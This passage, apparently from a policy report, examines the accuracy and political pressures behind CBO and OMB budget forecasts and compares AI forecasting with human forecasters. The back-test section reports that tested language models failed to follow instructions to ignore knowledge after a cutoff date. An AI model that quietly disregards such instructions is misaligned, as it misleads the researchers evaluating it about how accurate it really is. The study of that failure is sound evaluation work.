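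Critics make two main claims about the direction of CBO's errors. Dublois (2025) told the House Ways and Means Committee that CBO tends to underestimate the cost of expanding government and overstate the cost of tax relief. Open the Books makes a similar claim about major laws, though it calls CBO's routine forecasts generally accurate. Bruce Thompson, a former assistant Treasury secretary, argues that CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue and that this encourages tax increases. *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (Thompson 2026) notes that CBO underestimated corporate tax receipts in five of the last six years.

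The recent figures support Thompson, though the longer record does not. CBO also underestimated total revenue in five of the six years from 2020 to 2025. Since 1983, however, overestimates and underestimates of revenue have been about equally common, and the average error is a slight overestimate. If the two were equally likely and independent from year to year, five or more underestimates would occur in about 11 percent of six-year periods.

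CBO's spending errors are more lopsided, but in the opposite direction from Dublois's charge. CBO overestimated total spending in about three-quarters of the years from 1993 to 2024, which is hard to attribute to chance. These are errors in baseline projections, though, so CBO could still underestimate the cost of new programs.

Economists commonly test for statistical bias by comparing the average error with the amount it would vary by chance:

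*t* = average error / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much they vary around their average. A value of *t* above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance if the errors are independent. For CBO's two-year growth forecasts, *t* is close to zero. For its two-year forecasts of the three-month interest rate, the average error is 0.5 points, *s* is about 1.1 and *n* is 41, so *t* is about 3. Consecutive two-year forecasts overlap, which weakens the evidence. Counting only half of them lowers *t* to about 2.

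CBO's interest rate forecasts probably have a statistical bias. But the Blue Chip consensus has the same average error, and private forecasters have no obvious reason to share a political slant with CBO. The long fall in interest rates is a simpler explanation for the error than political slant.

Lists of bad scores are weaker evidence because critics choose the examples. The Foundation for Government Accountability's *Scoring CBO's Scores* presents ten of the worst errors of this century, from an agency that by its count produces 600 to 800 cost estimates a year. At that rate, CBO has produced more than 15,000 since 2000. With that many estimates, even unbiased analysts would make some very large errors in both directions, so a critic of any political persuasion could find ten that support their view.

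Some comparisons also use estimates that cover different periods or policies. Open the Books calls the Affordable Care Act a "trillion-dollar miss" because CBO estimated $788 billion for 2010 to 2019 and later $1.76 trillion for 2012 to 2022. The main coverage provisions began in 2014, so the first period includes six years of them and the second includes nine. A program with a constant annual cost would cost 50 percent more in the second period even if both estimates were correct. Open the Books acknowledges the extra three years but still presents the whole difference as a miss. It also compares an estimate for the 2021 child tax credit with a higher one for extending the credit, which is a different policy.

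A proper test of political slant would take a random sample of CBO's scores, check each against the best available figure for the actual outcome, and compare the average errors for the two parties' bills. An overall average could hide a slant, because if CBO underestimated the costs of one party's bills by 10 percent and overestimated the other's by 10 percent, its average error could still be zero. CBO's annual accuracy reports cover the budget as a whole and do not compare errors by party. Critics including the National Taxpayers Union Foundation want Congress to require later reviews of major laws.

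CBO mostly answers its critics by pointing to the rules it works under and publishing its record. CBO (2026) has posted the code and data outsiders need to repeat its evaluation of its budget projections, and it plans a new report on the accuracy of its revenue projections. Few of the private groups that criticize or compete with CBO have published as long a record of their own errors.

### The benchmark for AI

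To forecast two-year economic growth more accurately than CBO, an AI system would need a root mean square error below 1.3 percentage points. That would also beat the average of about 50 private forecasts. A system that only matched CBO might still be useful if it were much cheaper or faster.

Proving that the system was better would take a long time. Suppose its true root mean square error were 1.0 point, a large improvement. With one forecast a year and errors unrelated to CBO's, it would take roughly 90 years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. If the same surprises affected both sets of forecasts, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would take about 20 years. Testing the system on many variables or countries would shorten the wait, though a single global recession could affect all of them.

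The comparison would also have to give both sides the same task. A system that correctly guessed in June 2024 that tariffs would rise could have beaten CBO's revenue projection by more than $100 billion, but it would have broken the rule that makes the baseline a neutral benchmark. For a system that follows CBO's rules, the fairer target for that year is the agency's 4 percent revenue error excluding customs duties.

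Budget estimates for new laws have no comparable accuracy target, because nobody has a reliable average error for them. Accuracy in forecasting growth is a poor substitute, since it requires different skills. Even if an AI system predicted growth better than CBO for 20 years, that record would not be evidence for its estimate that 60 percent of eligible people would claim a new $2,000 benefit.

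## How politics and budget rules shape official numbers

Politics affects official estimates, as do honest mistakes. Governments are optimistic in their own forecasts, neutral analysts apply rules that favor some policies over others, and politicians pressure analysts whose figures they dislike. AI could remove some of this influence, move it to a different stage of the work, or hide it.

### Optimistic forecasts by governments

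Governments have a reason to forecast strong growth, because it makes their plans look affordable. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. The table shows how over-optimistic the forecasts were on average, according to *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), a summary of his work by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth too optimistic by |
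|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 percent of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.8 percent of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| 3 | 1.5 percent of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

The American and British budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3 percent of GDP, roughly the size of both countries' average deficits. Both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear, but the deficits persisted.

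These errors alone do not prove a political motive. Private forecasters also fail to predict recessions, and the 2008 financial crisis made most forecasts from that decade look too high. Frankel found better evidence by comparing countries. Governments subject to the euro area's deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP made more biased forecasts than other governments. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that exceeded the limit predicted every year, until the crisis of 2010, that they would get back under it.

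A small change in the growth forecast can bring a projected deficit under a limit such as 3 percent of GDP. Suppose a government expects revenue of €450 billion and spending of €484 billion in an economy of €1,000 billion, so its deficit is 3.4 percent of GDP. If it forecasts an economy 1 percent larger and revenue grows in proportion, the forecast deficit falls to 2.9 percent without any change in policy.

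Some governments are less optimistic. *Authorities' Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, by Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues, studied six countries from 2000 to 2018 and found no general optimism in most of the governments' forecasts of the budget balance.

### A budget built on 3 percent growth

The US administration's budget for fiscal year 2027 depends heavily on an assumption by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that the economy will grow by an average of 3.0 percent a year after inflation through 2036. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast 1.8 percent. American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget* compares the budget's results under both agencies' assumptions.

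| Result in 2036 | OMB's assumptions | CBO's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| Spending | $11.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion |
| Deficit | 2.6 percent of GDP | 6.2 percent of GDP |
| Debt | 94 percent of GDP | 121 percent of GDP |

CBO's assumptions lower revenue by $7.8 trillion over the whole period. Faster growth lowers the debt ratio by raising revenue and by enlarging the economy to which the debt is compared. The implied size of the economy in 2036 is about $52 trillion under OMB's assumptions and $47 trillion under CBO's. Dividing the debt in OMB's version by the economy in CBO's gives about 106 percent. Roughly 15 of the 27 percentage points between the two debt ratios therefore come from lower borrowing, and 12 from the larger economy.

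The President's proposals contribute very little to the improvement. In OMB's own projection without them, debt would be 95 percent of GDP in 2036, according to CRFB's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget*. (CRFB is the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits.)

Growth of 3 percent is possible, because CBO's five-year growth forecasts have typically missed by about 1.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.2-point gap between its forecast and OMB's. But administrations' five-year growth forecasts have been too high by an average of 0.5 points, so their record gives little reason to prefer OMB's number. OMB compares its past errors with those of CBO and private forecasters in *Analytical Perspectives* (2026). In September 2026, growth was closer to private forecasts from April than to the administration's, according to Econbrowser's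 *The Blackest Black Box Mid-Session Review Ever*.

OMB did about as well as CBO at forecasting the fiscal 2026 deficit. CBO forecast $1.853 trillion in February (Lawder and Cowan, Reuters), and OMB's budget forecast $2.1 trillion. The actual deficit was about $2 trillion (Halaschak 2026, *Federal deficit rose to $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*). A single year's deficit is a weak test of OMB's optimism, because an extra percentage point of growth has little effect in one year and a large effect over ten.

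Using AI would not by itself keep politics out of official forecasts. A system can do all the arithmetic correctly using a growth rate that officials gave it. If it proposed 2 percent, officials could overrule it or reword their instructions until it proposed 3. They would be most tempted to do so when the forecast determines whether the government breaks a budget rule, as it does in the euro area.

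Outsiders might benefit more from AI. American Action Forum had to piece together the totals in the 2027 budget because OMB did not publish full tables. With AI, a small group could quickly repeat that work for any assumed growth rate, provided the government released enough data. Capretta (2026), in *The Office of Management and Budget's Minimalist Mid-Session Review*, complains that OMB's September update of the budget contains little useful information about the government's finances. According to CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, the White House Council of Economic Advisers claimed $5.1 trillion in deficit reduction, excluding interest, without releasing the underlying data. Without that data, an AI system could assess whether the total was plausible but not check the calculation.

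### Neutral analysts and tilted rules

CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) have less reason than a government to be optimistic, but they work under rules that Congress wrote. Sarin argues that scorekeeping "can be neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs". She accepts that the analysts are honest but objects that they mostly count effects on the budget, within ten years, and often with the size of the economy held fixed. These limits usually capture a program's costs but leave out many of its benefits, so the estimates will make long-term public investment look like a worse deal than it is.

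One of her examples is the $80 billion that Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2022. CBO expected the money to bring in about $200 billion in extra taxes over ten years, which would reduce deficits by about $120 billion after subtracting the funding. But scorekeeping guidelines prevent analysts from counting revenue from additional enforcement funding, so the official score included only the $80 billion cost.

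Sarin believes the true return is much larger. When the IRS audits more people, others may pay more tax for fear of an audit. If this deterrence brings in as much as enforcement does directly, her yearly figures add up to about $890 billion in the first ten years and nearly $2 trillion in the next ten. These totals depend on assumed rates of return, and on the IRS getting enough money later to keep the staff it hires. Sarin also worked on tax enforcement at the Treasury. Incomplete early records show less revenue than even CBO expected. Her point about the guidelines does not depend on the larger estimates, because CBO's own figures turn the cost into a saving.

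The guidelines probably have a sensible purpose. Without them, lawmakers could claim to pay for almost any program by giving an agency money to fight waste and counting a generous estimate of the savings.

An AI system that followed the guidelines would also report an $80 billion cost. It should, because an analyst who ignored the rules would be making a decision that belongs to Congress. But readers might see the figure as more objective because a machine produced it. An agency could reduce that risk by having the system include the expected revenue and the effects after year ten, which would take little extra work.

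### When one assumption decides the result

Official numbers can also be tilted by analysts' choices of assumptions on which economists disagree. Sarin's example is the tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets such as shares. People can avoid the tax by not selling, so a higher rate reduces sales. Economists measure this response with an elasticity. In a simple calculation, an elasticity of −0.7 means that doubling the tax rate cuts the gains people realize by 70 percent.

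Suppose people realize $1,250 billion in gains a year and pay 20 percent in tax, or $250 billion. The table shows the effect of raising the rate to 40 percent.

| Elasticity | Gains after the increase | Tax revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,250 billion | $500 billion | +$250 billion |
| −0.3 | $875 billion | $350 billion | +$100 billion |
| −0.5 | $625 billion | $250 billion | None |
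| −0.7 | $375 billion | $150 billion | −$100 billion |

JCT uses an elasticity of about −0.7. It estimated that a smaller increase, to a top rate of 25 percent, would raise $123.4 billion over ten years. Sarin and her colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale ran the same proposal through their own model with different elasticities. The results ranged from a gain of $557.5 billion if people did not respond at all to a loss of $1.1 billion at an elasticity of −0.9. Analysts could defend an estimate at the low end of this range if they preferred lower taxes, or one close to the high end if they preferred higher taxes.

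AI could produce a table like this for every score. But Doug Elmendorf, a former CBO director whom Sarin quotes, said that when CBO gave ranges, people who wanted a low figure cited the bottom and people who wanted a high one cited the top. Publishing the range would show lawmakers how much the score depends on one choice, though they would still need a single number to apply budget rules.

### Tax cuts and economic growth

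Conservatives complain that conventional scores make tax cuts look more expensive than they are, because the scores leave out revenue from any growth the cuts cause.

Supporters of tax cuts have already won a partial remedy. House rules call for scorekeepers to include economy-wide effects for major bills, meaning those with a gross budgetary effect of at least 0.25 percent of GDP in any year, or about $80 billion today. Sarin thinks this remedy is also biased, because scorekeepers are better equipped to model how taxes affect growth than how spending does. When JCT analyzed a permanent expansion of the child tax credit, it estimated a conventional cost of $1.25 trillion and added $113 billion to that for economic effects, mainly because parents would work less. JCT acknowledged that it did not count any long-run gains from lower child poverty.

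CBO expects the 2025 tax and spending law to increase growth, which will reduce deficits by $280 billion over ten years, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. It also expects the law to raise interest rates, which will add $405 billion to federal borrowing costs. Conservatives are therefore right that the conventional score leaves out revenue from growth, but it also leaves out the larger interest cost. Including both effects makes the law about $125 billion more expensive.

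This result depends on CBO's economic model, and the law's supporters expected much more growth. Republican lawmakers used a growth forecast of 2.6 percent a year when they passed it, according to the Peterson Foundation's *Three Reasons Why Assuming 3 Percent Growth Is a Budget Gimmick*. An AI system asked for a dynamic score would also have to choose a model, and its choice could favor either side.

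### The 2025 fight over the baseline

The biggest dispute over the 2025 law was about the baseline. The individual tax cuts of 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, so extending them would cost trillions of dollars under the usual current-law baseline. Senate Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue and therefore counted the extension as costing nothing. Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, claimed the authority to choose the baseline, and the Republican majority backed him over Democratic objections.

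CRFB's *Mid-Session Review Offers a Dose of Fiscal Fantasy* uses CBO's figures to give the sums at stake for 2025 to 2035. The last column below uses the same estimates but includes the extension in the baseline.

| Part of the law | Current law | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the 2017 tax cuts | Adds $4.3 trillion to deficits | No effect |
| Additional tax cuts | Adds $0.9 trillion | Adds $0.9 trillion |
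| Spending reductions | Saves $1.4 trillion | Saves $1.4 trillion |
| Total | Adds $3.8 trillion | Saves $0.5 trillion |

The choice of baseline had legal as well as political consequences. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the bill may not increase deficits after the period it covers. A permanent extension of the tax cuts would break that rule under a current-law baseline, but the extension itself does not count as an increase under a current-policy baseline.

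CBO's baseline extends most large spending programs past their expiry dates, but not temporary tax cuts. Supporters of the current-policy baseline can point to this inconsistency, and it seems fair to treat tax cuts the same way as spending.

The objection to a current-policy baseline is that Congress could switch to it between passing a policy and renewing it. Suppose Congress creates a benefit that costs $12 billion a year for only five years, for a score of $60 billion, and then renews it for ten years. Under a current-law baseline, the renewal's score is $120 billion, and the two scores correctly add up to $180 billion. If Congress adopts a current-policy baseline just before the renewal, the renewal's score is zero, and the $120 billion never appears in any score.

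The choice of baseline can also make deficits appear to shrink. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Mid-Session Review* (2025) opens by claiming that President Trump's policies had cut deficits in half in six months. In CRFB's comparison, OMB starts with $33.6 trillion in projected deficits and subtracts $16.1 trillion, or 48 percent. The CBO-based version starts with $23.6 trillion and subtracts only $1.2 trillion, or 5 percent. OMB's starting point was higher partly because it included the cost of extending the tax cuts. OMB also counted $5.6 trillion in savings from economic changes, while the CBO-based version counted a $0.5 trillion cost.

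An AI system could score the law accurately under either baseline. An agency could set the baseline once, in the system's standing instructions, and a user who asked what a bill would cost might never learn that the answer depended on it. This political choice would look like a software setting. The system could easily report both totals by default, but only if the officials who control it wanted that.

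### Pressure on the analysts

Politicians who cannot change the rules can still attack the people who apply them. While Congress debated the 2025 law, President Trump accused CBO of deliberately forecasting low growth, and the White House press secretary said the agency had a history of being wrong. The charge that Democrats controlled the agency was odd, since its director, Phillip Swagel, had served in the Treasury under President George W. Bush. CBO did not raise its forecast in response to these attacks.

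In March 2025, Representative Claudia Tenney introduced H.R. 2524, a bill to let the chairs of most House committees use a cost estimate from one of the ten largest accounting firms instead of CBO's. CBO would then not have to prepare its own estimate. According to a summary on congress.wiki, the bill has not advanced since its introduction and could create conflicts of interest, because these firms also work for companies that the legislation under review could affect.

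If ten firms each estimated a bill's cost, a committee chair could pick the lowest estimate. A bill's sponsor could choose among rival scores in much the same way, but the chair's number would count under budget rules. Getting several estimates from AI systems would cost less than getting them from firms, and the chair would not need to tell anyone about the rejected ones.

Trump went further with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose employment and inflation figures feed into forecasts by CBO and almost every other forecaster. In August 2025 he fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report with large downward revisions. He accused her of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence. He first nominated the conservative economist E.J. Antoni to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it.

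On August 7, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, as the bureau's commissioner. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that no evidence of data manipulation has emerged since the firing. The bureau kept publishing bad news, including large downward revisions hours before the vote.

The bureau's capacity has so far suffered more than its independence. More than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the beginning of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations across the government, and most of the jobs it has advertised are entry-level. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, worries that the administration will apply a new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career, to statistical staff. The category removes job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, and unions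 argue that it will make them easier to replace with loyalists.

Although a language model has no job to lose, a president can replace the people who choose the model, write its instructions and decide whether to publish its results. Many economists noticed when Trump fired McEntarfer, but they would be much less likely to notice if an official instructed a system to use optimistic assumptions. AI could therefore move political pressure from a large professional staff to a few people whose decisions are hard to see.

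Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce the change in advance and publish the supporting research. The same procedure would help with AI, since an agency could treat a new model version or a new standing instruction as a change of method.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could investigate whether an agency had kept such a promise, but its independence is now in dispute. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, to lead GAO for 15 years. GAO has found that the administration repeatedly broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, and its head can sue over such violations. Democrats accused Republicans of rushing to install an ally before losing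 control of Congress. *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the nomination still faced obstacles in the Senate eight days after it was made.

### What independence achieves

Chile offers an encouraging example of protecting official forecasts from politics. In 2000 it gave independent expert panels the job of estimating the long-run trends its budget rule depends on. Frankel (2011) reports in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications* that Chile's official forecasts have not been too optimistic since then, even in booms. But Chile might have become a more careful forecaster even without the panels.

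In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) tried to separate the effect of independent fiscal institutions from other causes. They collected the budget projections that governments in 55 European and Latin American countries made between 1998 and 2019. Their method, staggered difference-in-differences, relies on countries having created these institutions in different years.

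Suppose that country A creates an institution in 2010, and its typical error in forecasting growth falls from 2.0 to 1.2 percentage points. Country B does not have one yet, and its error falls from 2.0 to 1.7 points over the same period, perhaps because the world economy has become calmer. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(1.2 − 2.0) − (1.7 − 2.0) = −0.5 percentage points

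Metz and colleagues found that the institutions reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. They think the delay fits the idea that governments gradually become more careful to protect their reputations, because they expect someone to expose a bad forecast. A simpler explanation is that a new institution needs several years to learn how to check a budget.

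The method works only if the errors in countries A and B would have changed by the same amount without the new institution. This is doubtful for parts of Europe, where many countries created their institutions after the debt crisis, just as the European Union was tightening other budget rules. The data also end before the pandemic, and the average effect combines results from institutions with very different powers. Smaller errors might come from better forecasting methods rather than less political optimism.

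Independent oversight does not guarantee good forecasts. France has had a fiscal council since 2013, yet its revenue fell short of the forecast by more than €20 billion in 2023 and about twice that in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *French Auditors Call for Credible Government Forecasts* (2025). More accurate forecasts may not lead to smaller deficits either. Most estimates in Marcano, Sánchez and Puente's *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?* (2024) show no significant effect of fiscal councils on how governments managed their budgets.

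Independent forecasters also need information, and the government often has the best information. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, examined deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007. They found that European Commission and OECD forecasts had some of the same problems as national governments' forecasts. Staff at both organizations knew that governments had private information about their budgets, so they gave weight to official forecasts and may have absorbed their political optimism.

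Suppose an outside forecaster expects a deficit of 3 percent of GDP and the government predicts 2 percent. The forecaster averages the two and publishes 2.5 percent. If the government had no private information and was merely being optimistic, the independent forecast now contains half of the government's bias. An AI system that treats official projections as evidence could make the same mistake, even without political instructions.

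## How accurate AI systems are at forecasting and policy analysis

The best AI systems now predict events over the next few months about as well as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast the economy over several years, and very little on how well they estimate a policy's effects, which is the main work of a budget office.

### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has run contests between AI bots and professional forecasters since 2024. In the contest for early 2026, typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Forecasters give a single probability for yes-or-no questions, a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions, and a probability distribution for numerical questions.

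Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another, usually by taking the median. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 questions could not get a bot onto the team.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the scoring. A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. This rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has an 80 percent chance can expect an average score of −0.50 by saying 80 percent, −0.53 by saying 70 and −0.54 by saying 90. For two teams answering a yes-or-no question, the comparison comes down to:

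Bots' score = 100 × ln(*p* of bots / *p* of professionals)

Here *p* is the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. The table shows the average that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports for each contest.

| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
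| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals gave 60 percent to an event that happened, a gap of 20 points would mean that the bots gave it about 49 percent, and a gap of 0.26 points would mean about 59.8 percent. The summer result is a statistical tie, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94 percent of the time between equally good teams.

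A few questions can decide a contest this close. If one team gives an event a 95 percent chance, another gives it 99 percent, and the event doesn't happen, the second team scores 161 points lower than the first on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, the difference is 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between the professionals and the bots in spring 2026. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions in that contest, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

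The tie applies only to the best bots working as a team. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The leading bots are also specialized systems. According to its maker, the winner of the spring contest runs several searches for news and background on each question, asks several language models for forecasts and combines the results. An ordinary AI tool bought by an agency may not forecast this well, although *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

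In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026)). The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places, and the leading bot had 661 points to the leading person's 621. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

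The Metaculus Cup's ranking somewhat favors bots. Metaculus adds up each entrant's scores and counts a skipped question as zero, so a bot that answers every question has an advantage over a good forecaster who doesn't have time to. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3 percent, but 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

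### A second comparison, and its critics

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data series, including economic ones. The others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern one-off events.

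In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which usually take more judgment than data questions.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains how to interpret scores for forecasting accuracy. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by assigning a probability of 68.9 percent to each of a series of events that all happened. Superforecasters and the best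 AI systems are therefore much better than guesswork but far from perfect.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison is also weakened because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering newer questions. It adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, so the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

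Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while good forecasters resist overreacting to news. It also says that language models have not equaled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. Metaculus's contests are better evidence because AI systems and human forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time, and the results also show near-parity.

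Good Judgment's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Metaculus's contest questions are all short-term, because the organizers need results within months. The contests therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for five or ten years ahead.

### Forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates

Contest results are most relevant to the near-term parts of an economic forecast. AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's data questions by May 2026. Harford reports that AI systems predict interest rate decisions as well as financial markets do, but no better. Those predictions add little for an agency, which can look up market prices for free. AI forecasts would be more useful on questions that no market covers, such as how many people will claim a new benefit.

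In 2024 Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, had Google's PaLM model produce retrospective forecasts of US inflation for 2019 to 2023. In most years, its errors were smaller overall than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The result may not carry over to official forecasts of future inflation, because the test took place after 2023 and PaLM's training data could have included reports of the surge in inflation.

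Some researchers instead build a language model into a statistical program for extending data series. *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* cites a study in which such programs did just as well at a range of forecasting tasks after the researchers removed the language model. This is a reason to doubt that technique, but it is weaker evidence against systems that read the news and reason about it, as the contest winners do.

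There appears to be no comparable published test for tax revenue, where CBO's own average error is 6 percent for the coming year.

### Why back-tests mislead

Economists normally back-test a forecasting method on past cases whose outcomes are known. They give a statistical model data up to 2005, use it to predict 2006, then add another year of data and repeat. This works because the model contains only the data they gave it, whereas a language model's training data usually already includes information about 2006.

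Researchers who test models on past events often try to prevent hindsight by telling the model to ignore what it knows about later events. For example, in *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) told Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, that it was May 15, 2005, and not to use any knowledge from after May 2002 except three statistics in the prompt: a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0 percent, growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent. They then asked it to forecast the interest rate a year later.

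The model answered 5.0 percent, which was the actual rate on May 15, 2006. Its explanation was that the Federal Reserve had raised rates by 2 to 2.25 points within a year in earlier episodes. An economist could have made the same argument in 2005, so one correct answer doesn't prove that the model used information about the outcome, but the explanation doesn't rule it out.

Eliseev and Seleznev, who work at Russia's central bank, devised a test of whether a model follows an instruction to ignore everything after a cutoff date. They run the same prompt many times with the real date and many times with a fake date far beyond the model's release, keeping the statistics and the instruction the same. Nobody has written about what happened after the fake date, so the model's training data contains no outcome that could influence the forecast. If the model follows the instruction, the two sets of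 forecasts should be similar. If they average, for example, 4.9 percent with the real date in 2006 and 4.1 percent with the fake one, the date has affected the forecast, probably because the model associates 2006 with high rates.

A second version of the test checks whether background knowledge of a period inflates a model's back-test results, even if the model recalls none of the outcomes. A model that cannot recall the 2006 interest rate may still have been trained on thousands of articles about the economic debates of 2005. It will have been trained on nothing about the months after its own release, when an agency would use it. Web search can supply some of the missing background, but perhaps not all of it.

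None of the models that Eliseev and Seleznev tried passed either version. The tests don't measure how much of a model's apparent accuracy comes from memory, and a shift may not come from memory at all, since a forecaster might reasonably expect interest rates to behave differently in a distant year. Still, Eliseev and Seleznev list four studies of economic forecasting with language models, including the one on inflation. All four graded the models on periods their training data could have covered, so they are poor evidence that AI can match professional economists.

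There are other ways to guard against the problem, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Test only on outcomes from after the model's release | Very few results are available |
| Tell the model to ignore later knowledge | The model may not comply |
| Train separate models on text up to a given year | Existing ones are far smaller than current models |
| Test on simulated worlds that nobody has written about | Skill may not carry over to the real world |

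Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model's knowledge often doesn't end at the training cutoff its developer states, and cite *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) for an example. That paper also describes how using a search engine to recreate what people knew in the past can introduce bias.

The shortage of results to check against is the most serious of these drawbacks for official forecasts. The United States publishes a first estimate of economic growth four times a year, so a model released in January 2026 had about three new figures to predict by December. Nobody can check its two-year forecast until 2028, and most agencies will have replaced the model by then.

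### Predicting what a policy would change

Producing a budget score requires estimating the difference between two futures, which is a different task from predicting an event. Alexander distinguishes two kinds of forecast that are easy to confuse. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast gives the effect of one event on the other.

Suppose Congress expands unemployment benefits mostly in recessions, and each expansion raises the unemployment rate by 0.2 percentage points because some people search longer for work. The table shows 100 hypothetical years.

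| Type of year | Years with an expansion | Average unemployment | Years without one | Average unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 16 | 8.2 percent | 4 | 8.0 percent |
| No recession | 8 | 4.7 percent | 72 | 4.5 percent |
| All years | 24 | 7.0 percent | 76 | 4.7 percent |

A forecaster can be perfectly accurate in expecting 7.0 percent unemployment if Congress expands benefits and 4.7 percent if it doesn't, even though reading the gap as the policy's effect would overstate that effect more than tenfold. Estimating the true effect requires comparing similar years. Alexander suggests that an AI system could make many such comparisons, varying one factor at a time, which would be tedious for a person. At least one company already does something similar, but no study has tested how well it works.

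About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Researchers there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters, and that a new test would give better figures within a few months. In an earlier experiment, the head of PolicyEngine, the tax and benefit simulator, asked language models for economic forecasts that depended on who won an election. He says in *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* that he knew of no back-tests of such forecasts.

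Simulations avoid the problem that only one future ever happens. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused computer simulations, described the situation to 24 language models and asked what would happen next. They then ran each simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point. If an event occurred in 300 of the runs, its true probability was about 30 percent. For yes-or-no questions of middling probability, they scored each forecast by how far it was from that figure:

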